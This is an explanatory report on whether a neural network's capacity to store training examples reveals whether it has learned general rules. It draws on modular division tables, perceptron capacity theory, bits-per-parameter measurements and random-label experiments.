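# Does a neural network's capacity to store examples show whether it has learned general rules?

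## What does it mean for a network to store examples or to learn a rule?

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a photograph or a line of text, into an output, such as a category or the next word. The adjustable numbers inside the function are called parameters. Training starts them at random values, then runs examples through the network and shifts each parameter a little in the direction that brings the output closer to the right answer. Small research networks have a few thousand parameters, and large language models have billions.

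After enough training, a network may give right answers because its parameters hold a record of particular examples, or because they carry out a procedure that works out the answer. The difference shows on new cases, since a record doesn't help with a case it doesn't contain. Parameters can hold only a limited amount of information. We can measure that limit and the examples in the same unit, and so work out whether the examples would fit, but people have drawn several different conclusions from this comparison.

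The training set is the collection of examples used to train a network. Each example pairs an input with a label, the answer the network should give. Researchers keep other labelled examples, the test set, out of training. The share of test examples that the network gets right measures generalisation, which means correct performance on cases outside the training set. Training reduces the loss, a number that grows as the network's outputs get further from the labels. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* defines an epoch as one full pass through the training set. The experiments below range from 100 epochs or fewer to 200,000.

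*Generalization*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, describes two students who prepare for an exam using past papers. Ellie memorises every past answer, while Irene has a poor memory but is good at spotting patterns. If the exam reuses old questions, Ellie scores 100% and Irene perhaps 90%, but if every question is new, Irene still scores 90% and Ellie may freeze. Storing examples and finding patterns are two separate properties, as a small table of arithmetic shows, though this otherwise good illustration makes them look like opposite ends of one scale.

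### The division table

Arithmetic modulo 113 uses only the whole numbers from 0 to 112. After 112 the count returns to 0, like the hours on a clock, so 60 + 60 is 7. The product of two numbers is the remainder when their ordinary product is divided by 113. Dividing *a* by *b* means finding the number *c* for which *b* × *c* leaves the remainder *a*. For example, 3/7 is 65, because 7 × 65 = 455, which is four times 113 with 3 left over. Since 113 is prime, exactly one such *c* exists for every *a* and every *b* except 0. With 113 choices for *a* and 112 for *b*, the full division table has 12,656 entries.

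A very short procedure produces the whole table, even though the entries look random. Knowing that 3/7 = 65 gives little hint that the neighbouring entries are 4/7 = 49 and 3/8 = 71. To find *a*/*b*, the procedure tries 0, 1, 2 and so on as *c* until *b* × *c* leaves remainder *a* when divided by 113. In Python, the nineteen-character expression `a*pow(b,-1,113)%113` computes any entry.

This combination is why researchers keep coming back to modular arithmetic. Liu and Lu (2026) point out in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence* that in most tasks, unseen examples can share local patterns with the training data, so a high test score may come from a shortcut rather than the rule.

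Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, trained small transformers (the type of network behind today's language models) on tables of this kind for ten primes, including 113. Each input consists of *a*, a division sign, *b* and an equals sign. For the prime 113, the network's vocabulary has 115 entries, the 113 numbers and the two signs, and the network outputs a probability for each. Song and Ye trained networks with 17,500 to about 32 million parameters on a random half of this table, 6,328 entries, and tested them on the other half.

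How much room would a plain list of the training answers take? The unit is the bit, the information in the answer to one yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Three bits pick out one of eight equally likely options, and in general log₂(*N*) bits pick out one of *N*. One symbol out of 115 costs log₂(115), about 6.85 bits, so the list comes to

6,328 × log₂(115) ≈ 43,300 bits,

or some 5.4 kilobytes. This covers only the answers and takes the questions as known. It is also slightly generous, because the two signs are never answers to a division; counting 113 options brings the total down by about 160 bits. The larger figure matches the random data that Song and Ye used for measuring capacity, where any of the 115 symbols can be the answer.

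The more important assumption, that the answers have no pattern, is false. Nineteen characters of Python, or 152 bits, are enough to produce them. That count leaves out the machinery for division, which the Python interpreter already contains but a network has to build out of parameters. Song and Ye do not attempt to count how many bits that takes, so we know the exact length of the list but not of the rule in the form a network would need.

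In this report, a rule is a procedure that is much shorter than the list of cases it covers and gives the right answer on unseen ones. This definition is based on a test that Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, borrows from the philosopher Daniel Dennett: a pattern in some data is real if there is a description of it that is shorter than listing the data and predicts clearly better than chance. A lookup table, meaning a stored list of questions and answers, is too long to pass this test, and a short formula that gives wrong answers predicts too poorly.

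This allows for partial success. A learner might pick up only two facts, that zero divided by anything is zero and that anything divided by one is itself. Those facts are general, but they cover only 224 entries, less than 2% of the table.

### Both, either or neither

Four small programs, each written by someone who has seen only the training half, can show the difference between storing examples and having a rule. The first holds the list of 6,328 answers and picks a number at random for any other question. It makes no mistakes on the training half and gets about one new question in 113 right, so it stores examples without having a rule. The second is the line of Python above. It is right everywhere and doesn't depend on which entries were in the training half, so it has a rule and stores no examples. If the training half contained misprints, such as 20 as the answer to 3/7, a third program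 could check a short list of misprints and compute everything else, so it would both store examples and have a rule. The fourth prints 0 for every question. It does neither, though it is right for the 112 entries where *a* is 0.

If the table has no misprints, a perfect training score can't show whether the network has stored a list or learned a rule, because both give 65 for 3/7. The two give different answers on a misprinted entry, so the network's output shows which one it is using for that entry.

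In *To Grok or not to Grok*, Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) applied this device to addition modulo a prime and found all four combinations in real networks. They trained on half the table, with 35% of the correct labels replaced by random ones. Without further constraint, the network reproduced the wrong labels and also got nearly all the unseen sums right. When they added weight decay, a penalty that keeps parameters small, the network gave the true sum even where its training label had been wrong, so its training score settled near 65% while its test score reached 100%.

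With a large enough share of random labels, or with fewer training examples, the networks fitted every label but did no better than chance on new sums. With very strong weight decay, they did poorly on both training examples and new sums. Liu and Lu later also found the most surprising outcome, that networks could fit wrong labels and still answer unseen sums, using the prime 113 and training on half the addition table.

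Song and Ye used no wrong labels on the division table. The smallest transformers trained on it are the clearest example of networks that neither stored the examples nor learned the rule. Within the training time allowed, their accuracy stayed low on both the training half of the table and the held-out half.

It is also easy to make a network store examples without learning a rule in tasks other than arithmetic. Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, replaced the training labels in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, with classes drawn at random. In this random-label test, any success on the training set has to be memorisation. Twenty networks that differed only in their random starting values agreed almost perfectly on the training photographs but scored near chance on new ones. They also disagreed with one another on the new photographs,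 and the disagreement grew as each network's predictions became more confident. With the true labels, disagreement stayed low on both old and new photographs. Fitting the same random labels therefore did not lead the networks to a common way of classifying new photographs.

### What a network could hold and what it does hold

Storage capacity is the largest amount of patternless data, in bits, that a given network can hold after a given training procedure. It depends on the network and the procedure, but not on the network's eventual task. Memorisation is the information that a particular trained network holds about individual training examples, beyond what the general pattern in the data would supply. Generalisation is how well the network performs on new cases.

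The loss can be used to measure the first two. If the network assigns probability *q* to the correct symbol, writing that symbol down takes −log₂(*q*) bits with the network's help, compared with 6.85 bits without it. Song and Ye add up the bits saved over the training set. The total is zero if the network spreads probability evenly over all 115 symbols, and 43,300 bits if it is certain of every correct answer. On the division table, a network could reach the full total either by storing a list or by learning a rule, so the total doesn't show which it did. On random labels, a network can save bits only by storing examples, so the highest total it reaches there is the estimate of its capacity. Published estimates range from under one bit per parameter to about four.

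Separating memorisation from the general pattern takes another step. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, give the example of a language model whose training text includes the value of 2¹⁰⁰, all 31 digits of it. A model that later produces those digits may have kept them, or it may have done the multiplication. Their definition compares two code lengths for a training example *x*:

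memorisation of *x* = H(*x* | reference) − H(*x* | reference and trained network)

Here H stands for the number of bits needed to write *x* down, and the reference is a model that already has the general pattern. If the reference is the rule of division, the answer 3/7 = 65 takes no bits, so the trained network cannot shorten it and the memorisation is zero. The misprint 3/7 = 20 takes nearly 7 bits even with the rule, and a network that reproduces it with confidence has memorised those bits.

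By this definition, a lookup table of 6,328 correct answers contains no memorised answers, because the rule would have supplied every one. The table does show which questions were in the training half, which is nearly one bit of information for each of the 12,656 entries. This is a good reason to study storage with wrong or random labels, where the pattern supplies nothing and the count is not in dispute.

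*The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) uses two error rates instead of bits. The first is the share of randomly labelled training examples that the network gets wrong when tested on them again. The second is the share of new inputs on which its answer differs from the rule's. English verbs, one of the paper's illustrations, require both memorization and generalization, because "jumped" follows a rule but "went" has to be remembered.

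Capacity is a ceiling on memorisation. How much of the space under the ceiling a network fills, and with what, is an empirical matter.

### Three inferences from capacity

Some people infer that a network with ample room to store its training examples has merely stored them. For example, if a network can hold 100,000 bits and fits all 6,328 training answers, it had room to store the answers twice over, and on this inference it has done nothing more than store them. Freeborn recounts an older version of this reasoning from early statistical learning theory. A model with more free parameters than training examples can in principle give each example a parameter of its own, and theorists expected memorisation to take over once capacity was large enough relative to the data. He also repeats the remark attributed to the mathematician John von Neumann, "With four parameters I can fit an elephant".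 The inference is stronger than the claim that a perfect fit by such a model is no evidence of a rule, because it takes the fit as a sign that there is no rule.

**Running out of room brings rules.** Let the training set grow until the list no longer fits, or shrink the network until it doesn't. Training must then reduce the loss some other way, and regularities in the data are what remains. Deep Learning with Python, a widely used textbook, offers this as practical advice: limit what a network can memorise, and the optimisation will have to concentrate on the most prominent patterns, which are likelier to hold for new data. Morris and colleagues report something like it as an observation. Their language models memorised until their capacity was full, and from that point memorisation fell as generalisation set in. An older slogan, which Farné and colleagues quote as a long-held view, has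 it that "generalization begins where memorization ends". This is a claim about cause and effect during training, and it predicts when rule learning should start. (Some networks reach the rule only long after they have fitted the training set, which any such account of timing has to accommodate.)

**Too little room proves a rule.** Suppose a trained network can hold 20,000 bits and answers all 6,328 training questions correctly. A list of the answers takes 43,300 bits, which is too many to fit, so the network must contain something shorter than the list. Dive into Deep Learning similarly argues that if a class of models cannot fit arbitrary labels, then a model from it that fits the actual ones "must have discovered a pattern". The argument applies only to networks that succeed, however they were trained, so a small network that fails the questions is not a counterexample. It has to show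 first that a network without room for the list contains something shorter, and then that this is a procedure that also works on the 6,328 entries the network never saw.

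## How much can a network store, and how is that measured?

The smallest network whose storage capacity is known exactly is a single artificial neuron, or linear unit, that sorts inputs into two classes. It takes a list of *d* numbers, multiplies each by its own adjustable parameter, called a weight, and adds up the products. It outputs +1 if the sum is positive and −1 if it is negative. Each input is a point in *d*-dimensional space, and the weights define a flat boundary through the origin that separates the points labeled +1 from those labeled −1. There are 2ᴺ ways to label *N* points. If the unit can reproduce every one of these labelings, each with some choice of weights, it can store any set of labels for those points.

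### Two labels per weight

*Geometrical and Statistical Properties of Systems of Linear Inequalities* (Cover, 1965) uses a theorem from classical geometry to count the labellings of a set of points that a linear threshold unit can reproduce. The count requires the points to be in general position, which rules out cases such as two points in the plane lying on the same line through the origin.

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, derives the count, C(*N*, *d*), by adding one point at a time. Every labelling that the unit can already produce extends to the new point with at least one label. It extends with both labels if the boundary can pass exactly through the new point without disturbing the old labels, because a slight tilt then puts the point on either side. Forcing the boundary through a given point costs one weight's worth of freedom, so C(*N*, *d* − 1) labellings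 have this property. Therefore

C(*N* + 1, *d*) = C(*N*, *d*) + C(*N*, *d* − 1).

A single point can take either label, so C(1, *d*) = 2. Applying the equation repeatedly from there leads to

C(*N*, *d*) = 2 × [(*N*−1 choose 0) + (*N*−1 choose 1) + … + (*N*−1 choose *d*−1)],

where (*n* choose *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* things out of *n*.

For two weights and four points, the formula gives 2 × (1 + 3) = 8 of the 16 labellings. We can check this by placing the four points along a quarter circle centred on the origin. A straight line through the origin crosses the arc at most once, so the labels can change at most once along it. The change can happen in any of the three gaps and in either direction, which makes six labellings, and in two more all the points have the same label. The unit can't produce +, −, +, − because the labels change three times. It can produce 6 of the 8 labellings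 of three points, but only 10 of the 32 labellings of five.

Dividing the count by 2ᴺ gives the chance that the unit can reproduce labels picked at random. This equals the chance of getting fewer than *d* heads in *N* − 1 tosses of a fair coin. If *N* = 2*d*, there are 2*d* − 1 tosses. Because that number is odd, fewer than *d* heads is as likely as *d* or more, so the unit can reproduce exactly half of all labellings.

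For large units, the fraction of labellings that can be fitted drops steeply around this point. A unit with 100 weights can fit every labelling of 100 points, almost every labelling of 150, half the labellings of 200, and fewer than one in a thousand of 250. Cover therefore put the capacity at "2 patterns per variable weight" in an earlier technical report, *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units* (1964). Each label is one bit, so that is 2 bits per parameter.

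Cover also asked when the training labels determine the label of a new point. A new point is ambiguous if weights that fit the training labels can put it in either class. Suppose a large unit has fitted α random points per weight. While α is below 2, nearly every new point is ambiguous. Above 2, the ambiguous share is about 1/(α − 1), or one in nine at ten points per weight. So a unit that still fits its training labels past its typical capacity has little freedom in how it classifies new points. This doesn't mean it has learned a rule, because the labels in this calculation are random and new points therefore have no correct label.

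In 1988 the physicist Elizabeth Gardner reached the limit of two points per weight with a different method. She calculated what fraction of all possible weight settings reproduces a random set of labels. The fraction shrinks as points are added, and in a large unit it falls to zero at two points per weight. According to *The space of interactions in neural networks* (1989), this method gives much else besides the capacity, including the typical number of networks that make a given number of errors.

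It also covers a stricter requirement, that every point lie at least a distance κ from the boundary. The formula appears in *Negative spherical perceptron* (2013):

capacity per weight = 1 / ∫ (*z* + κ)² φ(*z*) d*z*, with *z* running from −κ to infinity,

where φ is the standard bell curve and the typical distance of a random point from the boundary is 1. At κ = 0 the integral is one half, so the capacity is 2. At κ = 1 it is only about 0.52, so a unit that has to keep its answers well clear of the boundary can store about a quarter as many.

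Shcherbina and Tirozzi proved Gardner's prediction in 2002, according to *A note on the capacity of the binary perceptron* (2024). The note covers a unit whose weights can take only two values. Each weight is then a single bit, so the unit can store at most one label per weight, and its capacity comes to about 0.833 labels per weight. Weights with unlimited decimal places therefore store only 2.4 times as much as one-bit weights.

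All these figures are for random points, and capacity can be higher or lower for other data. *Computational models of learning and synaptic plasticity* (2024) states that correlated patterns raise the capacity. But *Storage of correlated patterns in a perceptron* finds capacities below 2 when similar patterns need different labels.

Häberle and Bölcskei (2026), in *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures*, extend Cover's theory to data that fill only a small part of the space of possible inputs, as photographs do among all possible arrangements of pixels. They break the data into components and count the dimensions each one spans. The capacity is twice the smallest count. If the inputs have 1,000 coordinates but all lie in one ten-dimensional subspace, a unit with 1,000 weights has a capacity of 20 points, not 2,000. So even for the simplest network, we can't work out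 the capacity from the number of parameters without knowing something about the data.

### Fewer parameters, longer numbers

Modern networks arrange many units in layers, and each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs. A common type of unit, the ReLU, outputs its sum if that is positive and zero otherwise. *Small ReLU networks are powerful memorizers* (Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie, 2018) defines the memorisation capacity of such a network as the largest *N* for which it can fit any labels on any *N* distinct inputs. A related measure, the VC dimension, is less demanding because it requires the network to fit every possible labelling of only one set of *N* inputs.

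Yun and colleagues proved that two layers of 2√*N* units each, between the input and a single output, are enough to memorise any *N* examples. For 10,000 inputs of 100 numbers each, an earlier construction needed 1.02 million connections between units, and theirs needs about 60,600. They also showed that a network with layers of 2,000, 2,000 and 4,000 units could fit any labelling of a million photographs into 1,000 classes. More generally, memorisation capacity grows at least in proportion to the number of connections, and at a fixed depth it can't grow much faster. These proofs show that suitable weights exist, but Yun and colleagues construct the weights by hand, and training might never find them.

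Other constructions seem to need far fewer parameters. *Memorization Capacity of Invariant Convolutional Neural Nets* (Dirksen, Finke and Geuchen, 2026) reviews two of them, both for inputs that are not too close together. Ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, Park and colleagues (2021) needed about *N*^(2/3) parameters to store *N* examples, and Vardi and colleagues (2022) needed about √*N*. For a million examples, √*N* would be 1,000 parameters, or one for every 1,000 labels.

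A counting argument explains how this is possible. Each of the 2ᴺ labellings needs its own setting of the parameters, and it takes *N* bits to tell 2ᴺ settings apart. Rajput, Papailiopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *An Exponential Improvement on the Memorization Capacity of Deep Threshold Networks*, apply this bound to models of every kind, not only neural networks. If 1,000 parameters hold a million arbitrary labels, each must carry about 1,000 bits on average, but computers usually store a parameter in 16 or 32 bits. The √*N* networks need few parameters because they pack many labels into the digits of each one. The network that Rajput and colleagues construct uses only small whole numbers as weights beyond its first layer, but it needs roughly as many weights as examples.

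The number of parameters in a network limits its storage only in combination with the precision of each parameter. A network with 16-bit parameters can't hold more than 16 bits per parameter, whatever its design. Experiments are needed to determine how much of that capacity ordinary training can fill.

### Measuring capacity with random tokens

Morris and colleagues measured this capacity for language models built like GPT-2, an early model from OpenAI. A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability for each possible next token. For this experiment, a computer picked each token at random from 2,048 meaningless symbols and grouped the tokens into sequences of 64.

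The calculation starts with the entropy of the data, which measures how much information it contains. Each token is one of 2,048 possibilities and takes log₂(2,048) = 11 bits, so a 64-token sequence takes 64 × 11 = 704 bits and *N* sequences take 704*N* bits. Because the tokens are independent and equally likely, no code can use fewer bits on average.

Next, the researchers trained a network from random starting values for a million steps, with 2,048 sequences in each step. They calculated how many bits it would take to encode the same data using the trained network, again counting −log₂(*q*) bits for a token to which the network gives probability *q*. The amount stored is the entropy minus this code length, which is at most 704 bits per sequence.

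A single dataset may be too small to fill the network, so Morris and colleagues repeated the procedure with more and more sequences. The network stored small datasets completely, but beyond a certain size, adding data no longer increased the amount stored. The researchers took the maximum amount stored across all dataset sizes as the network's capacity.

The amount stored by one network with 6.86 million parameters levelled off at 25.1 million bits, enough for about 35,700 sequences. A set of 20,000 sequences would fit, but the network could store only about a third of the bits in a set of 100,000.

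Across networks of 100,000 to 20 million parameters, capacity grew almost linearly with size, at about 3.6 bits per parameter. But estimates for individual networks with 16-bit parameters ranged from 2.86 to 3.94 bits per parameter, with a mean of 3.51.

Morris and colleagues also tested the estimate on data they had not used to derive it. They fixed the number of sequences at 4,096 and predicted that the amount stored would be the smaller of the data's entropy and the estimated capacity. The predictions were off by an average of 1.7% when they varied the sequence length and 1.8% when they varied the number of symbols. They presented the work at ICML 2026, a large machine-learning conference, as *How much can language models memorize?*, with the estimate still at about 3.6.

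They then repeated the measurements with 32-bit parameters. This doubled each network's size on disk, but the mean capacity rose only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, or about 9%. The networks used about 22% of the bits in a 16-bit parameter and 12% of those in a 32-bit one. Trained networks evidently don't store the list in the far digits of each number, as the √*N* constructions do. Something other than the number format limits them, most likely how finely gradient-based training can set each parameter while fitting thousands of examples at once.

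### Why other studies find less

Two other groups measured less storage per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) had earlier estimated about 2 bits per parameter in *Physics of Language Models*, and Song and Ye reported 0.785 for the small transformers they trained on modular arithmetic.

| Study | What the network had to store | Parameters | Training | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Every token of random 64-token sequences | 100,000 to 20 million | One million steps | 3.51 (16-bit), 3.83 (32-bit) |
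| Allen-Zhu and Li | Facts about invented people, written as English sentences | 1 million to 500 million | 1,000 exposures to each fact | About 2 |
| Song and Ye | One random label for each random four-token input | About 5,500 to 20,700 | Up to 5,000 epochs, with strong penalties | 0.785 |

Allen-Zhu and Li made up people with a name, a gender, a birth date, a birth city, a university, a subject, an employer and a place of work. They chose the values at random, except that the employer determined the place of work. Each person's facts, excluding the name, contain 47.6 bits. They explain that the data had to be random because someone could build any fixed dataset into a network's design, and the network could then reproduce it without any trained parameters. They counted only the bits in the names and facts, although the networks also had to learn the sentences around them. No network stored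 more than 2.3 bits per parameter, and every network that needed to store no more than 1.8 recalled the facts almost perfectly. At 1.8 bits per parameter, storing 10 million people, or about 516 million bits including their names, requires a network of about 290 million parameters.

This figure depended heavily on training. With 100 exposures to each fact instead of 1,000, peak capacity fell to about 1 bit per parameter. At 100 exposures, making seven-eighths of the training text useless filler also cut the amount of useful information stored by a factor of 20. Putting a special marker in front of the useful passages reduced that loss to a factor of two. Rounding the trained parameters to 8 bits did not noticeably reduce capacity, but rounding them to 4 bits reduced it to 0.7 bits per parameter. This agrees with the small gain that Morris and colleagues later found from doubling the precision,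 since both results reflect information stored in the parameters' leading digits.

Song and Ye followed the method of Morris and colleagues but changed almost every setting. They counted 6.85 bits for each example's single label and none for its four input tokens, though the network had to tell the inputs apart to attach the right labels. Their networks were also much smaller than any in the other two studies.

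Probably more important, Song and Ye trained with strong weight decay and dropout, which both work against storing examples. Dropout switches off a random fifth of certain internal values at every training step, so the network can't rely on any one of them. Song and Ye chose these settings to match their experiments on the division table, because they wanted to know how much a network could store under the same training. For that purpose, 0.785 is the right figure and 3.6 is much too high.

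None of the three groups repeated its measurement under another's settings, so we can't say how much each difference contributes. But the exposure experiment shows that training length alone can account for a twofold difference.

Even so, people have begun to use these figures as if they were constant. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), which estimates the size of undisclosed language models from the facts they know, combines the estimates of 2 and 3.6 into a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter. That range may be reasonable for large models after long training, but 0.785 is far below it. The 43,300-bit list for half the division table would fit into about 12,000 parameters at 3.6 bits each, 21,700 at 2 bits and 55,200 at 0.785.

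Every one of these figures is also a lower bound. Training lowers the loss step by step and may stop short of the best parameters. Morris and colleagues saw signs of this with their largest datasets, of 4 million and 8 million sequences, where the amount stored was below the plateau and they expected it to keep rising with more training. A million steps of 2,048 sequences make only 256 passes through 8 million sequences, compared with 128,000 passes through 16,000. Their formal definition of capacity also takes the maximum over every possible kind of data, and an experiment can try only a few. Song and Ye likewise describe their maxima as amounts that their networks did store, not as a ceiling for the architecture.

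The measured capacity is therefore a lower bound on what a network of that size can store. A network trained in the same way has room for a list smaller than the measured capacity, but the measurement alone doesn't rule out that some network of that size could hold a larger one.

### Dividing memorisation from generalisation

With random tokens there is no pattern to learn, so everything the network saves counts as memorisation. For ordinary text, Morris and colleagues divide the saving in two. One part is memorisation as defined earlier, the bits that the trained network saves on top of the reference model. They call it unintended memorisation. The rest is generalisation, which they treat as the intended kind, something that a language model is supposed to pick up:

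generalisation = H(*x*) − H(*x* | trained network) − unintended memorisation.

No algorithm can find the shortest possible description of arbitrary data, so they again use code lengths based on a model's probabilities. When the code can draw on both the reference and the trained network, they use whichever gives the passage a higher probability. They then measure memorisation of a passage as the number of bits by which its code is shorter under the trained network than under the reference, or zero if it isn't shorter.

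Suppose a passage takes 400 bits to write down without any model and 150 bits with the trained network, a saving of 250. If the reference model needs 200 bits, the network has memorised 50 bits and generalised 200. If a stronger reference needs only 140, the network has memorised nothing and all 250 bits are generalisation. If a weaker one needs 300, the network has memorised 150. The amount memorised therefore depends on the reference, even when the network and the passage stay the same.

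This problem doesn't arise with random tokens, because the researchers know exactly how the data was generated and can use that process as the reference. Nobody can describe English text that exactly, so Morris and colleagues used two substitutes. The first was a network of the same size trained on their entire collection of text. Under this reference, memorisation is what a network keeps from its own examples beyond what an equally large network would learn from all the data. The second was whichever model predicted held-out text best, which could have many more parameters. A small network predicts a passage better than that model only if it has stored the passage in some detail, and its measured memorisation is zero on any passage it predicts less well.

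## If a network could store its whole training set, has it learned nothing more?

Learning theorists distrusted networks that could store all their training data long before anyone measured that capacity in bits. The mathematics behind their distrust supports the claim that a perfect fit by such a network is no evidence that it has learned a general rule, but it doesn't support the stronger claim that the network has learned no rule.

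If someone picks a classifier without looking at any data and then tests it on 50,000 random examples, its error rate on them will be close to its true error, the error rate on all cases from the same source, just as a large opinion poll comes close to the election result. This argument doesn't apply to training error, the error rate on the training examples, because training picks the classifier after seeing those examples and may pick one that happens to do well on exactly those. Training error will still be close to true error if the class of classifiers has a property called uniform convergence. This means that, for nearly every large enough training set, the two errors are close for all the classifiers in the class at once, and therefore for whichever one training picks. Theorists call the difference between the two errors the generalisation gap.

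Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn explain in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (2026) that a class has uniform convergence exactly when its capacity is finite. For two-way classification, this capacity is the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. By Cover's formula, a linear unit with *d* weights can produce every labelling of *d* points in general position but misses two of the labellings of *d* + 1 such points, so its VC dimension is *d*. In other classes, the VC dimension can differ greatly from the number of parameters. For example, classifiers that label a number *x* by the sign of sin(α*x*) have one parameter, α, but an infinite VC dimension.

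### When the bound is useful and when it is empty

A standard bound, which goes back to Vapnik and Chervonenkis in 1971, holds for at least 95% of training sets. For *m* examples, two labels and a VC dimension *D* of at most 2*m*,

generalisation gap ≤ √( (8/*m*) × [*D* × ln(2e*m*/*D*) + ln 80] ),

where e is about 2.718. With 50,000 examples and a VC dimension of 10, the right-hand side is 0.13. A classifier from this class that gets 2% of its training examples wrong therefore has a true error of at most 15%, which is useful to know when guessing gets 50% wrong.

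With the same 50,000 examples but a VC dimension of 100,000, the right-hand side becomes 4.0, or 400%. No error rate can exceed 100%, so the bound gives no information. Theorists call such bounds vacuous. With 50,000 examples, the bound is vacuous for VC dimensions of about 1,140 or more.

*What Size Net Gives Valid Generalization?* (Baum and Haussler, 1988) turned this reasoning into advice on network size. To be confident that a network with *W* weights has an error below ε, we need on the order of *W*/ε training examples, times a logarithmic factor. For 10% error, that is at least ten examples per weight, before including the logarithmic factor. Many modern networks have far more weights than examples.

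Low capacity is sufficient for the guarantee that a network will generalise. It is also necessary, because the guarantee has to hold for every possible source of data, including the most unhelpful. But as Sterkenburg and colleagues point out, a network without the guarantee can still generalise on a particular source of data.

A program that can store its whole training set may still use a general rule. For example, a program could check whether the division formula reproduces every training answer, use the formula if it does, and otherwise store the answers in a list. This program can fit any labels, so its capacity is as large as possible and no generalization bound based on capacity applies to it. It still answers the other half of the division table correctly when trained on half of it, but if the training answers are random, it stores them and fails on everything else.

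### The same network on true and random labels

Real networks behaved rather like this program. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained several networks on the 50,000 training photographs of CIFAR-10, once with the true labels and once with random ones. The runs in the table used neither weight decay nor altered copies of the photographs. Inception and AlexNet are convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across an image. The other two networks are plain stacks of units.

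| Network | Parameters | True labels: accuracy on training / new photographs | Random labels: accuracy on training / new photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 100% / 85.75% | 100% / 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 100% / 76.07% | 99.82% / 9.86% |
| Three layers of 512 units | 1,735,178 | 100% / 52.39% | 100% / 10.48% |
| One layer of 512 units | 1,209,866 | 100% / 50.51% | 99.34% / 10.61% |

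With ten classes, guessing gets 10% right. The 50,000 random labels contain about 166,000 bits (50,000 × log₂(10)), so Inception needed to store only about a tenth of a bit per parameter. Even the lowest capacity estimate in the previous section is nearly eight times that, although it comes from a different kind of network.

The Inception network had room to store its whole training set, since it did so when the labels were random. It then got about 10% of new photographs right, but after training on the true labels it got 85.75% right. If having room to store the examples meant that a network only stored them, the second score would also have been about 10%. The network's capacity was the same in both runs, so capacity can't explain the difference. It can't explain the differences between networks either. The three-layer network has slightly more parameters than Inception and also fits the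 training set perfectly, but it gets only 52% of new photographs right.

Inception may still have stored some examples when the labels were true. If it had used only general patterns, we would expect it to miss about 14% of the training photographs too, or some 7,000. It missed none, so it had probably memorised something about many of those 7,000.

Zhang and colleagues also trained networks on partly corrupted labels, giving each label a fixed probability of being replaced by a random class. The networks fitted all of these training sets perfectly, but their error on new photographs rose steadily towards the 90% expected from random guessing as the corruption increased. They were evidently learning whatever pattern remained while also fitting the wrong labels. The networks could also fit images made of random pixels, and training on those started to make progress sooner than training on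 real photographs with random labels. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because random-pixel images are easier to tell apart than photographs of similar objects.

The result held at a larger scale on ImageNet, which has 1,281,167 training photographs in 1,000 classes. Without regularisation (measures against overfitting, such as weight decay and dropout), a full-size Inception network correctly classified 99.53% of the training photographs and 59.80% of new ones. When trained on random labels, it matched 95.20% of the training labels and classified 0.11% of new photographs correctly, where chance is 0.1%. The researchers hadn't adjusted the training settings for random labels. With dropout and weight decay switched on, the network still fitted 91.18% of the random labels.

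*A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2017) defines effective capacity as the set of classifiers that a given network and training procedure can reach on at least one dataset. This set must be large too, because the random-label runs used the same procedure and reached classifiers for arbitrary labels. The classical account therefore can't be rescued by saying that training reaches only a small part of what a network could express. Rademacher complexity, another classical measure, has the same problem. It is the average agreement between random ±1 labels and the classifier in the class that fits them best. If a network can fit all random labels, its Rademacher complexity is 1, the highest possible value, and the bound based on it is vacuous.

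### A network built only to store

Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer ReLU network with 2*n* + *d* weights can fit any labels on any *n* distinct inputs of *d* numbers each. The network uses *d* weights to turn each input into a single number, with the weights chosen so that no two inputs get the same number. Each hidden unit has a threshold just below a different one of these numbers. It outputs the input's number minus its threshold if the result is positive, and zero otherwise. The smallest number therefore activates one unit, the next smallest activates two, and so on. The output weights can then be set one at a time in that order, because each new unit can correct the output for its own input without changing the output for any earlier one.

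Suppose a network has to store the inputs 1, 2 and 3 with the labels 1, 0 and 1. It has three units with thresholds at 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, and each unit's activation is the amount by which the input exceeds its threshold, or 0 if it doesn't. Input 1 activates only the first unit, at 0.5, so that unit needs an output weight of 2 to produce the label 1. For input 2, the first unit contributes 3, so the second unit, active at 0.5, needs a weight of −6 to bring the total to 0. For input 3, the first two units contribute 5 − 9 = −4, so the third unit, also active at 0.5, needs a weight of 10 to bring the total to 1. The network fits all three examples exactly, but it outputs −2 for a new input of 2.5, which isn't close to either label.

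This construction needs 203,072 weights for 100,000 colour photographs of CIFAR-10's size, each made of 3,072 numbers. A network of that size therefore has a VC dimension large enough to make the bound above 400% or worse. Inception has eight times as many parameters, but ordinary training on true labels led it to a far more useful solution than this construction.

### How networks fit real data and noise

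If networks stored real data in the same way as noise, training should look alike in both cases. Arpit and colleagues tested this by training 100 networks for a single pass through the data, each with different starting values and a different order of examples. With real data, nearly all the networks got certain examples right and certain others wrong. With noise as inputs, how often the networks got each example right varied no more than chance would produce. This makes sense if real examples share patterns, since the ones that fit a common pattern are easy from the start, whereas a network has to fit every noise example separately.

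Adding examples also lengthened training much more for noise than for real data. A network can get most of what it needs to fit a new photograph of a ship from earlier ones, but earlier examples don't help it fit a new random one.

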